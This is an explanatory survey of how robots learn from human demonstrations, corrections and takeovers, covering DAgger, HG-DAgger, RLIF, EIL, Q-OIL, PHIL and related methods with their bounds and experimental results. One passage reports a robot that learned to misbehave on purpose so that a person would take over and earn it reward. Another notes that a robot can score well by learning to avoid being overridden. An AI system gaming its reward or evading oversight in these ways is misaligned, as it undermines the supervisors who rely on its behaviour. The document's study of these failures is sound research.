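If the robot gives left a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. The loss is zero only when the probability is 1. For a steering angle, designers usually use the squared difference between the robot's angle and the commanded one as the loss.

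This method is called behavioural cloning. It needs no reward, it ignores the supervisor's reasons, and it treats every commanded action as correct.

### Why complete demonstrations are not enough

In the simplest version, the supervisor drives the robot from the pharmacy to the ward several times, and the robot copies the recorded driving. The recordings only show the corridor from positions where a good driver would be. If the robot later drifts towards a wall, its camera shows a view that isn't in any recording, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it even further off course.

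Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the robot disagrees with the supervisor on a fraction ε of the steps along her own routes. Then

extra cost ≤ εT²

where the extra cost is the robot's total cost minus the supervisor's. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. Since no step costs more than 1, that is the worst possible cost, and the bound guarantees nothing.

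The worst case can happen. A robot might always take the wrong corridor out of the pharmacy but agree with the supervisor on the other 99 steps of her route. It would never reach those steps, because the wrong turn puts it in a part of the building it was not trained on, and it may do badly for the entire trip. A robot whose mistakes are spread evenly does somewhat better. If it has a 1% chance of leaving the route at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off the route. Either robot would be 99% accurate when tested on recordings of the supervisor's driving.

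### Labelling the states the robot reaches

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects labels for the states the robot itself reaches. After a first round of demonstrations, the robot drives itself while the supervisor names the action she would take in each state. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. If the robot enters the wrong corridor, she labels that state "turn around", and the next policy can learn to do that. In the early rounds, the algorithm can also let the supervisor's actions control the robot on a random share of the steps, so it spends less time in states a better policy would never visit.

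The bound then grows in proportion to the number of steps:

extra cost ≤ uεT, plus a constant that does not depend on T

With the same ε and T, and with u = 1, the first term is 1 instead of 100.

The comparison depends on assumptions about ε and u. The error rate ε is now measured on the states the robot reaches, where 1% may be harder to achieve than on the supervisor's routes. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor acts perfectly from then on. If she can undo any wrong turn at a cost of 5, the bound is 5. If the robot can drive down a staircase, u may be as large as 100, in which case DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for plain demonstrations.

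The proof also requires enough rounds (roughly in proportion to uT), plenty of data in each, and a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards from a single lowest point. The loss generally isn't strongly convex when the policy is a neural network. The guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last one.

### Letting the supervisor decide when to take over

DAgger assumes that a person can give good labels while the robot is driving. In the simplest form of DAgger, she moves a joystick that has no effect on the robot. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that people steer by watching how the machine responds, so their labels get worse without that response. Switching control at random between the person and the robot doesn't solve the problem, because the switching feels to her like a lag in the controls and she may overcorrect.

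In HG-DAgger, where HG stands for "human-gated", the person decides when to take over. She lets the robot drive until she thinks it has entered an unsafe state, then brings it back to safety and returns control. The system records training examples only while she is driving.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 human actions, and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds as the learner got more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had begun to spoil the labels. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left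 the road once, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the real-car test was too small for the results to be more than promising.

The method needs a supervisor who can spot danger and react in time, which rules out some fast machines. It also loses DAgger's guarantee, since the proof requires labels for all the states the robot visits. The labels often begin after the mistake. If the robot turns into the wrong corridor and the supervisor reverses it out, the new examples show how to reverse out of a corridor, but not what to do at the junction, unless she also steers the robot into the correct corridor.

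### Giving some steps more weight

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did on its own, including hours of good driving. Mandlekar and colleagues' Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) keeps those steps as training examples too. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, explain that this reinforces good behaviour and makes the policy more robust. To stop the robot's own steps from swamping the corrections, IWR multiplies the loss for each example by a weight w:

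L = −w · log π(a | s)

If a dataset contains 900 of the robot's steps and 100 takeover steps, giving each takeover step a weight of 9 makes the two groups count equally.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system for robots already at work. Sirius also gives takeover steps a high weight, and it reduces the weight of the steps just before a takeover, because the supervisor's decision to step in suggests that the robot was doing something wrong. In the corridor example, the robot would copy less of its own wrong turn, but it still wouldn't learn to go left.

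Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real manipulation tasks. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods achieved. They also found that the system could perform as well or better while keeping just 15% of its data.

Both methods assume that a supervisor who doesn't step in approves of what the robot is doing. If she is on the phone and doesn't notice the robot scraping along a wall, it will learn to do that.

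### Giving only a direction

A supervisor may know that the robot should go faster without knowing how fast. In Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), the supervisor gives only the direction in which the action should change. It is unrelated to MacGlashan and colleagues' method of the same name, which learns from ratings. Najar and Chetouani describe the corrective method as an alternative to rating methods such as TAMER.

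A designer can turn a signal such as "faster" into a label by adding a fixed step to the robot's own action. If the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and the step is 0.1, the label is 0.6. A large step can overshoot the speed the supervisor wants, while a small one makes her repeat herself. The label also depends on the action it starts from. If the robot should have stopped and turned around, 0.6 is a bad example to copy.

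### Combining corrections with ratings

A supervisor can't correct every mistake. A robot arm may knock an object off the table, or twist itself into a position she can't steer it out of. CEILing, the method in Chisari and colleagues' paper, lets her mark such stretches of behaviour as bad so that the robot doesn't copy them. She presses a button once when the behaviour turns bad and again when it recovers, so she doesn't have to rate each step. The loss gives a weight of 1 to steps she leaves alone, 0 to steps she marks as bad, and the same balancing weight as in IWR to steps she corrects.

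Twelve people aged 24 to 32 each practiced for five minutes and then trained a simulated robot arm. Every interactive method started from ten demonstrations and then ran for 100 attempts, or roughly 20 minutes. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded without help.

| Method | What the robot copies | Microwave | Button | Saucepan lid | Charger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
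| 10 demonstrations | The demonstrations | 78% | 25% | 28% | 20% | 38% |
| Ratings only | Its own steps that the person rated good | 81% | 41% | 42% | 32% | 49% |
| HG-DAgger | Corrections | 74% | 80% | 71% | 66% | 73% |
| 100 demonstrations | The demonstrations | 88% | 80% | 56% | 74% | 75% |
| IWR | Corrections and all its own steps | 88% | 92% | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| CEILing | Corrections and its own steps, except those rated bad | 92% | 94% | 91% | 90% | 92% |

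Corrections raised the average by 35 percentage points over the initial demonstrations, and ratings raised it by 11. This is good evidence for commands, but the comparison understates how useful ratings can be, because the ratings-only robot copied the steps people approved of and discarded the rest. It therefore learned nothing from "bad" ratings, whereas a TAMER agent does learn from them.

Comparing IWR with CEILing shows what a few ratings can add to corrections. People marked only 1% to 7% of steps as bad, yet CEILing did better than IWR on all four tasks. The gaps on individual tasks are small compared with the variation between users, except perhaps for the saucepan lid and the charger. Less skilled users gained the most, because they more often faced a mistake they couldn't fix. On a real arm, with one run for each task and method, the averages were 77% for HG-DAgger, 83% for IWR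 and 88.5% for CEILing.

### How good the commanded actions are

All these methods give takeovers the highest weight, on the assumption that the person's actions are right. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Q-OIL*. A simulated arm was learning three tasks by trial and error, supervised by eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely. They could take control at any time with a 3D mouse. About 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps were takeover steps.

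To score these actions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, together with an estimate of its action values. The only reward came at the goal, so an action's value falls with the number of steps still needed after it. That allowed them to convert values into time:

score = steps to the goal after the person's action / steps to the goal after the best action

Demonstrations averaged a score of 1.91 and takeovers 3.16, where lower is better and 1 is the best possible. In 83% of takeovers, the arm approached the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended up further away. The person's action was better than the robot's proposed action in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

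Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the people's actions with those the trained robot chose in the same states. The robot's actions had values at least as high, so copying the takeovers faithfully would have taught it actions no better than the ones it found by itself.

Several things may exaggerate the gap. People take over when the robot is in trouble, while demonstrations mostly pass through easy states. Participants watched the arm on a screen and could control only four kinds of movement. The value estimates may also be unreliable for actions the reference policy never tried. One small movement seldom triples the time a task takes, except close to the goal, where going from two steps to six is enough. Some of the people's actions were also different without being bad. For example, the robot might grasp an object from the left where the person preferred the right. Teegavarapu and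 colleagues consider this the better explanation for the difference between people's actions and the final policy's, since people and the policy both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time.

Q-OIL treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore. The robot learns from the task reward and gets a small bonus for each takeover step, which makes it more likely to try similar actions. It also copies the person's actions, but with a low weight. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less effect and the task reward determines what the robot learns.

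An action's value includes later rewards, so the bonus can also raise the value of the actions that led to it. If the robot drives down the wrong corridor and the supervisor then takes over, the bonus would raise the value of entering that corridor. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of the action values. The first includes the bonus for the current step and guides the policy. The second uses only the task reward, and both estimates use this second one to value later steps.

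Four people trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods. Q-OIL had the highest success rates, while HG-DAgger learned something but relied too heavily on imperfect corrections. On two harder tasks with a pair of real arms, the researchers compared Q-OIL with another method that combines copying and reinforcement learning but has no bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the other method, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%, compared with 30%. The supervisor also spent less time in control with Q-OIL. The second task had only ten test runs per method, and a single person trained the robots in the paper's other three real-world tasks, so these results provide little evidence about how well Q-OIL works with different supervisors.

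### When the label contains the robot's own choice

The recorded action is entirely the person's in a full takeover, but partly the robot's under blended control. Suppose the robot steers 10° right, the supervisor wants 20° left and her share of control is 0.3. The robot executes 0.7 × 10° right plus 0.3 × 20° left, which is 1° right. If it learns by copying the executed action, it learns to steer slightly right even though the supervisor wanted a sharp left turn.

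Repeating the correction helps, but slowly. If the robot learns each label perfectly and she nudges it again in the same way, the next labels are 5.3° and 9.7° left. After five rounds the label is only 15° left. If she stops nudging because the robot now clears the obstacle, the label never reaches 20°. BlenDAgger also trains on blended actions, so the same arithmetic applies whenever the robot keeps some control. A system that reads her joystick separately can avoid the problem by using her 20° as the label. This is harder with a push on a robot arm, where the sensors measure only the combined result.

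Blended labels also mix the influence of different people. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied whether one supervisor's influence can be removed from a robot, for example because that person has withdrawn consent. Three simulated users took turns correcting a simulated arm and a robot that carried objects through one of two gaps in a wall. To establish what successful removal would look like, the researchers reran the whole training without one user and compared the result with the output of each removal method.

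When users took over completely, replaying the other users' training sessions in their original order worked. The result was as close to the target as two training runs with different random seeds are to each other. When users only nudged the robot, with a 30% share of control, the result was 1.5 times that distance from the target in the delivery task and 1.7 times in the arm task. If one user has taught the robot to use the lower gap, another user's nudges contain some of that habit, so some of it remains after the first user's data is deleted.

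Correct labels solve only part of this problem. The researchers knew what their simulated users wanted, so they could replace each mixed label with the right one. For nudges of up to 30%, this removed 43% to 64% of the excess in how often the robot followed the deleted user's preferences, but hardly changed the overall distance from the target. The deleted user had also influenced which situations the others saw and corrected, and relabelling cannot supply corrections for situations that never arose. The effects were small, and the users were scripted with fixed preferences. Real people's influences would probably be harder to separate, because people change their minds and learn from watching each other's robots.

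### When to hand control back

Full takeovers keep the robot's choices out of the labels, but they can last too long. A supervisor who has rescued the robot may keep driving before handing back control. Those extra steps show the robot what it could already do, but they receive the weight meant for corrections. If she needs six seconds to recover and drives for ten in total, the extra steps make up 40% of the takeover data.

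Kelly and colleagues had already taken a step towards automatic switching. Their learner consisted of several neural networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the person took over. They used these records to set a disagreement threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided 12 times as often when it started in states above the threshold as in states below it.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates both the switch from robot to human control and the switch back. The system stores camera images and movements from successful runs. While the robot is in control, the system checks whether the current view and the robot's planned movements resemble those at the same stage of an earlier run. After two failed checks in a row, the person gets control. While she is in control, the policy keeps planning movements in the background, and the system compares these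 plans with all stages of the stored runs, since she may have completed part of the task. The robot gets control back after two successful checks.

The system sets the thresholds using expert demonstrations held out of training. While the robot is in control, each threshold would reject about 5% of the checks on those demonstrations. The thresholds for regaining control are stricter, and each would reject about 30%. This prevents control from switching back and forth.

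Tang and Zhi compared this system with manual takeovers on seven tasks for a pair of real robot arms, such as folding a towel and packing a box. The initial policy had learned from 30 demonstrations per task, and each round of takeovers added data from five successful runs. Each success rate comes from 25 test runs per task.

| Training data | Average success | Extra time under human control, per task |
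|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Plus ten full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Plus two rounds of manual takeovers | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Plus two rounds with AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Even manual takeovers improved the robot's performance more than ten additional demonstrations did, and they took less than half the time. DAgger's theory would predict this, since the labels cover states in which the robot had gone wrong. AutoIntervene did better still on average, although manual switching did slightly better on two of the seven tasks.

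Tang and Zhi attribute part of the advantage to shorter takeovers, but the experiment changed both when each takeover began and when it ended, so it doesn't show how much the timing of the return contributed. In a separate test of switching, they moved a box by 5 centimetres in ten runs and left it in place in ten others. AutoIntervene made every switch correctly and never interrupted a normal run. One of the older monitors, which uses the same threshold in both directions, kept returning control to the person almost as soon as she had given it up. The test covered a single movement (opening a lid) and a known disturbance.

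### When the supervisor's skill is the limit

Ross and colleagues' bounds both limit how much worse the robot can do than its supervisor, so even a perfect copy is only guaranteed to do as well as she does. But a robot can do better than its supervisor by copying her if her mistakes are random. Suppose she names the right one of two exits 80% of the time, and the robot hears five independent commands at each junction. If it learns the most frequent command, it is right 94% of the time.

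As with repeated orders, this fails if her mistakes share a cause. If she doesn't know about a new door to maternity, more commands only make the robot more certain that it should take the long way. Averaging itself can also do harm, as it does in linear blending. If she passes an empty bed on the left one day and on the right the next, a robot that minimises the squared difference from her steering angles will steer towards the middle, where the bed is. Designers can avoid this with a policy that represents several separate options, though the robot must still choose one and stick to it.

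A robot that learns by copying can also perform much worse than its supervisor. Kelly and colleagues note that a person has information the robot lacks. If she turns left because she heard an alarm, and the robot has only a camera, the training data will contain identical pictures with different labels, and the robot cannot learn which label to follow, however much it trains.

To improve on a supervisor's systematic mistakes, the robot needs evidence of success besides the commands. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulations, copying methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive with Q-OIL when the simulated supervisor succeeded on every attempt. Q-OIL's lead grew as the supervisor got worse, and it was largest with supervisors who succeeded only about half the time. Q-OIL had this advantage because it received a reward whenever the robot completed the task. Where nobody can measure success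 automatically, ratings can partly replace that reward, since judging a run often takes less skill than controlling the robot.

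## Learning from the fact that a command was needed

A takeover carries two pieces of information. If the supervisor steers the hospital robot out of the wrong corridor, her steering shows how to get out, and her decision to step in implies that the robot was doing something wrong. Leaving the robot alone implies that its behaviour was at least tolerable. The timing of her takeovers therefore amounts to a rating, even though she never presses a button marked "good" or "bad".

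Copying methods learn mainly from how the supervisor steers the robot. At most, they give less weight to the steps just before a takeover, as Sirius does. A system can go further and train the robot to avoid whatever made the supervisor step in. This is most useful when she is better at recognising mistakes than at correcting them.

### A reward made from interventions

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid the situations that made her brake.

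In each round of reinforcement learning via intervention feedback (RLIF), the robot acts on its own while the supervisor watches. When she steps in, the system gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last transition before the intervention (the state, the action and the resulting state). All other transitions get 0. She can keep control for a few steps or hand it back immediately. The system then adds her steps and the robot's to its dataset and trains the policy by off-policy reinforcement learning, which can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose.

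Suppose the hospital robot turns right at the junction, and the supervisor takes over five steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the last step before the takeover has an action value of −1, the step before that −0.9, and the right turn −0.9⁴, or about −0.66. If turning left never leads to a takeover, its value is 0, so the robot learns to go left. HG-DAgger might not teach the robot this, because its examples begin only with the takeover.

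The robot's best possible reward is 0, which it would also get by never leaving the pharmacy. The supervisor therefore has to step in when the robot dawdles as well as when it is in danger. A robot that makes fewer mistakes can also get the same reward as one that has learned to avoid being overridden.

### Supervisors who judge better than they drive

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: a robotic hand that rotates a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Each simulated supervisor had a policy for controlling the robot and a separate value function for judging it, so a supervisor could judge the robot well even if it controlled it poorly. If the value function rated the supervisor's action clearly better than the robot's, the supervisor took control with a probability of 95%. Otherwise, the probability was 5%. For comparison, other supervisors took control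 at random moments.

The pen scores below are success rates in per cent. For the walker and the hopper, 100 is the score of a reference expert. The last column gives the highest score among four variants of DAgger and HG-DAgger.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Pen | About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
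| Pen | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | About 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walker | About 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| Walker | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopper | About 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopper | About 40 | 108 | 104 | 43 |
| Hopper | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Luo and colleagues report that RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variants. The ratios in the table average 2.3, but they depend heavily on the supervisor. With the strongest supervisors, the methods scored about the same, though RLIF was slightly behind on the walker. With the weakest, RLIF scored 2.2 to 5.1 times as high.

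Copying a weak supervisor could also make performance worse. Every method started with a small set of expert demonstrations, and plain behavioural cloning on those scored 54 for the pen, 44 for the walker and 65 for the hopper. The best DAgger variants scored far lower after interventions from the weakest supervisors.

The supervisor's judgement mattered more than its skill at control. Luo and colleagues kept the way the weakest supervisor controlled the walker the same and replaced the value function used to decide when to step in. RLIF's score fell from 103 with a good value function to 67 with a mediocre one and 34 with a poor one.

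Their theory points the same way. It limits how far a policy that earns the most intervention reward can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the policy she judges by, shortfall of her own driving) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse the robot's action can be than hers before she steps in, and ε is how often the robot's action differs from hers or from that of the policy she judges by. For DAgger, the first term is how far her own driving falls short of the best policy. If the best policy is worth 10, the policy she judges by is worth 9, and her driving is worth 6, then the first term is 1 for RLIF and 4 for DAgger. The result assumes that she is more likely than not to step in when the robot's action is bad and to stay out when it isn't.

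On a real robot arm, a person intervened by touching a 3D mouse. The arm learned to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in all 20 test runs after six rounds of training. This took 20 minutes, including resets and computation. After seven rounds, it also unfolded a cloth with a 95% success rate. It had started with five imperfect demonstrations of each task.

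### Rating the steps before a takeover

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, had already combined the explicit and implicit signals in a method called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). Their robot learns a cost for each action in each state and chooses the cheapest action. The supervisor's behaviour puts three constraints on these costs:

- If she lets a step pass, its cost should be at or below a threshold.
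- If a step falls in the last stretch before a takeover, its cost should be above the threshold.
- If she performs an action during a takeover, it should cost less than any alternative in the same state.

Training reduces the loss, which is the total amount by which the costs violate the constraints. With a threshold of 0, a cost of 2 for a step the supervisor allowed adds 2 to the loss, and a cost of −1 adds nothing. The threshold reflects the goal, which is for the robot to drive well enough that she leaves it alone, even if its driving doesn't match hers.

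With EIL, the designer has to choose how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad, because EIL doesn't work backwards to find the decision that caused the takeover, as RLIF does. In Spencer and colleagues' tests with a one-tenth-size car, it was 15 steps, or about 3 metres of driving. If someone took over after 40 steps, the first 25 counted as good enough and the last 15 as bad.

The car had to learn a sharp right turn without hitting anything. HG-DAgger, which copied only the takeovers, learned to avoid collisions sooner than EIL. It needed 223 human steps out of 560 in total, while EIL needed 311 out of 1,120. Behavioural cloning still hadn't learned to avoid collisions after 1,680 human steps. But HG-DAgger's car weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than the EIL car's because most of its examples were abrupt rescues. The EIL car had also learned from the smooth stretches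 when nobody intervened.

Spencer and colleagues also prove that a robot can copy rescues almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. In contrast, EIL can learn to avoid that need even from a supervisor who can only press an emergency stop, provided that the robot can represent a policy that does so.

### Scoring the action that the supervisor replaced

A takeover also replaces an action the robot was about to perform. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) record both actions at every step of a takeover. They train the value of the person's action (steering left, for example) towards +1 and the value of the robot's proposed action (going right) towards −1.

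The method then spreads these values to the rest of the data with the usual update for action values, but without any reward:

Q(s, a) ← γ × the highest Q in the next state

With γ = 0.9, driving up to the junction gets a value of 0.9, because the robot can get +1 there by going left. Steps without an intervention have no label and get their values only through this update.

Peng and colleagues first considered giving +1 and −1 as ordinary rewards. But learning from a reward requires knowing the next state, and nobody knows what would have happened if the robot had carried out the rejected action. That left only the +1 for the person's actions. In a preliminary experiment, the robot learned to misbehave so that the person would take over and earn it the reward. RLIF avoids this problem by giving the −1 to the last action the robot carried out.

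The car also learns different things from the safety driver's braking under the two methods. In RLIF, the penalty spreads back to the decisions that led to the near-collision. In proxy value propagation, braking gets +1, so by the formula above, the action that brought the car to that point gets 0.9. The car learns to brake where its supervisor braked, but the labels don't train it to avoid getting there. The labels can also cancel out. If the supervisor keeps control longer than necessary and the car proposes the same action as hers, that action's value is trained towards both +1 and −1 and ends up near 0.

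The method nevertheless worked well in simulated driving. People used a keyboard to train a car in heavy traffic, and it reached its destination in 86% of test runs after 40,000 training steps, 14,600 of them human. IWR achieved 47% and HG-DAgger 5%, although both used more than twice as many human steps. These differences are large, though small ones would mean little because most of the competing human-supervised methods were run only once or a few times. Without the backward spread of values, proxy value propagation achieved only 22%. Training with a gamepad took about an hour for a similar number of steps as with the keyboard. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a person trained a car to drive a route in 16 minutes.

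### Correcting a plan before the robot carries it out

A person can judge a robot's next action earlier if they can see what it plans to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor wears a headset that draws the robot arm's planned path in the room. The system, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), shows the next 1.5 seconds of movement and updates the plan every half second. For example, if the path heads for the pot before the arm has picked up the carrot it should put there, the supervisor can take control before the arm goes the wrong way.

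While she is in control, the robot keeps planning and the headset keeps showing the plans. PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the movements the arm made over the same 1.5 seconds. Both start from the same position, so each pair shows what the robot would have done and what it did under correction. The last plan she sees before releasing control doesn't count as rejected, because her release implies that she accepts it.

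PHIL trains the policy to prefer the corrected movement with this loss:

L = −log σ(β × (ℓ(rejected plan) − ℓ(correction)))

Here ℓ is the policy's ordinary imitation loss, which is low for movements the policy is likely to produce. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the method distinguishes the rejected plan from the correction. If the imitation loss is 0.2 for the rejected plan and 0.6 for the correction, and β is 1, L is 0.91. If training reverses the two losses, L falls to 0.51. The robot also keeps training on its original demonstrations so it doesn't forget them.

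The researchers tested PHIL on four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. With five episodes of corrections, it succeeded in 70.3% of test runs on average, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a larger, pretrained model and three of the tasks, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. But PHIL used corrections that people gave with the headset, while HG-DAgger used corrections that they gave without it. Jiang and colleagues separated the two factors in further tests with few demonstrations. The averages over the four tasks are:

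| How people gave corrections | Copying the corrections | Preferring them to the rejected plans |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three episodes without, two with | 52% | 12% |

Previews and preferences helped mainly when used together. Without a preview, training on preferences did slightly worse than copying. Mixing the two kinds of corrections improved the copying method, bringing it close to PHIL's best result, but made PHIL perform much worse. On the carrot task, the robot trained on mixed preferences never succeeded.

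Jiang and colleagues don't explain this collapse. The two kinds of correction may contradict each other. When a person intervenes late, the preferred movement is often a retreat from a bad position, while a person who intervenes early shows how to continue the task. A method that pushes the policy away from rejected movements could then push it away from both kinds of movement. Each average in the table comes from 100 test runs but only one small set of corrections per task, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

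Robots that learn from late corrections sometimes perform a recovery when nothing has gone wrong, such as backing away from an object they could have picked up. Giving corrections with the preview also made these movements about ten times rarer.

### Adding a task reward

An implied rating shows that the supervisor objected, but not whether the task succeeded. If the robot can detect success, a designer can have it learn from the supervisor's actions during a takeover and use a task reward, rather than the implied rating, to judge the outcome.

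*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, which works this way. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniIntervene++* that HIL-SERL stores takeover steps twice, once with the original demonstrations and once with the data from the robot's own practice. Training draws on both stores, so the robot often trains on the supervisor's actions. Off-policy reinforcement learning then uses the task reward to improve on those actions.

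Learning from interventions can take a lot of human effort. When Lin and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on five real tasks, it succeeded 84% of the time on average, but with a human intervention rate of 54%. The intervention rate for towel folding was 77%. Their system replaces most takeovers with two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and the other carries out programmed movements based on the estimated positions of objects. A scheduler learns when to use each helper and when to let the robot practise alone. The system reduced the human intervention rate to 0.8% and raised average success to 90%. Someone still has to supply the demonstrations and program the movements for each task.

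Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π\*0.6 model with RECAP, a method that learns from a robot's experience and people's interventions. During training, the policy receives each action with a label indicating whether the action was better than the robot's usual behaviour. When the robot is at work, the designer can then give the policy the "better" label to get improved actions. According to *ROVE* (2026), methods such as RECAP and HIL-SERL typically assume that the actions people take during interventions are good.

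That assumption is doubtful for humanoid robots. In *ROVE*, a team led by the robotics company XPENG studied takeovers in which an operator used motion capture to control a humanoid's whole body and both hands. The operator first had to match the robot's posture, could not feel what it was touching, and often hesitated or pulled a hand back at the start, a period the researchers call the adaptation stage. A robot trained with HG-DAgger to copy these takeovers picked up the operators' hesitation and performed worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

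ROVE keeps the implied rating but applies it at the end of the operator's adaptation stage instead of at the start of the takeover. It subtracts 1 for each step and 500 for a failure or a takeover. If the operator finishes the task 200 steps after adapting, the state at the end of adaptation has a value of −200, while the states just before it have values of about −700. The robot therefore learns to avoid the operator's fumbling as well as its own mistake, and still learns from the recovery that follows.

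The same state can lead to a clumsy recovery in one run and a smooth one in another. Averaging these outcomes would make the state look worse than it has to be, so ROVE gives more weight to outcomes better than its current estimate. If a state leads equally often to values of −200 and −700, the average is −450. If outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, the estimate is −250. ROVE also learns to estimate values from videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands, which provide more examples of mistakes and recoveries.

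Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, the humanoid's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than RECAP. The researchers acknowledge that some of that difference may come from how ROVE estimates value rather than how it treats takeovers.

### Recognising the moment before a takeover

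When the robot later works alone, nobody will step in to mark its mistakes. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, trained a robot to recognise when someone would have stepped in. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), leaves the robot's original policy unchanged and adds a small adjustment to its movements. A classifier, called a gate, switches the adjustment on or off based on the current situation.

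ARC trains the gate on the five steps before each correction begins, while the robot is still in control. It doesn't use the steps during the correction, because the person has already changed those situations and a robot working alone may never reach them.

On ten runs without any human help, a gate trained on the corrections themselves never switched on, while the gate trained on the steps before them switched on in all ten. This shows that the second gate can respond to something in autonomous runs, but not that it always switches on at the right moment. On recorded runs of a marker-insertion task that it hadn't seen in training, it detected 17 of 36 upcoming corrections. It was also selective, staying on for only 8.5% of the time while the robot practised this task.

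ARC uses the corrections to work out which combinations of joint movements people tend to use, but doesn't copy the corrections' size or exact direction. Although the arm has seven joints, two or three combinations accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections. When the gate is open, the robot tries adjustments within those combinations, and a task reward determines which ones it keeps.

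Singh and colleagues collected eight to ten runs with corrections per task. They compared ARC with a version that predicted the person's corrections and applied them through the same gate. The table shows successes out of 12 attempts.

| Task | Original policy | With copied corrections | With ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

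Copying the corrections barely changed the total, with 11 successes in 36 attempts instead of 12, while ARC reached 27. Copied corrections were also too large. With both methods limited to the same combinations of joint movements, the typical adjustment was 0.52° with copying and 0.14° with ARC. A person who notices an error late has to make a bigger correction than a robot that starts correcting earlier. With so few attempts per task, the exact success rates are uncertain, but the results support using takeovers to find where the robot needs help and a task reward to learn what help it needs.

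### When a takeover or silence is misleading

All these methods assume that the supervisor intervenes because of what the robot has just done, but people take time to react. With the delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that MacGlashan and colleagues cite, a robot that takes ten steps a second takes two to eight more steps before the supervisor takes over.

Reinforcement learning can cope with short delays. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mistake eight steps before the penalty still receives 92% of it. The harmless steps in between receive even more, but the robot can learn that they are harmless if it also performs them in runs without a takeover. EIL is more sensitive to delay because it depends on a fixed window. If the window is too short, the mistake counts as good enough, and if it is too long, good driving counts as bad.

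Overly cautious supervisors sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. Those in RLIF's simulations did so on 5% of such steps, yet the method worked well. False alarms that occur everywhere at the same rate lower the value of every action by about the same amount, so the robot's preferences hardly change. Real people's false alarms are more likely to cluster. A supervisor who always takes over near a staircase may teach the robot to avoid that part of the building, even if the robot has never come close to falling.

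A supervisor's caution also reduces what the robot can learn from its own experience. Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold at which a simulated supervisor stepped in and found that an intermediate setting worked best. If she was too strict, the robot saw little of what happens after a mistake, and she had to do more of the driving. If she was too lenient, the robot got hardly any corrections to learn from.

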